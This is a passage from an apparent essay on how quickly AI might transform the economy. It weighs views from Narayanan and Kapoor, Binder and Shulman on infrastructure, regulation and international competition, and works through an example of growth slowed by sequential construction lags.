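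The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a slow transition. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Narayanan is mainly concerned with how slowly people and organisations change their behaviour. An account of a conversation with Narayanan, published by O'Reilly, puts more weight on physical construction. Cars needed better roads, tyres and brakes, a fuel network and redesigned cities before they could transform the economy, and AI now needs chips, data centres and power.

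Regulation could lengthen these delays, though Binder and Shulman both argue that countries would compete to host the new industry. Shulman contrasts it with nuclear power, which many countries restricted without losing much wealth or security. A country that refused an automated economy would give up far more, and one permissive country, such as the United Arab Emirates, could build at enormous scale and export the results. But Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down together. Such an agreement could keep growth well below any figure in the table, even if factories took only weeks to build.

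Infrastructure slows growth most when each part must wait for the one before it. Suppose five projects, each with a two-year effective lag, had to be completed one after another before any new capital could produce, and the economy had to pay for all of them at the start. The total lag would be ten years, and an economy with a reinvestment rate of 1 per year would double every four years. That is a quarter of the initial speed Davidson and Hadshar expect, but faster than Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.
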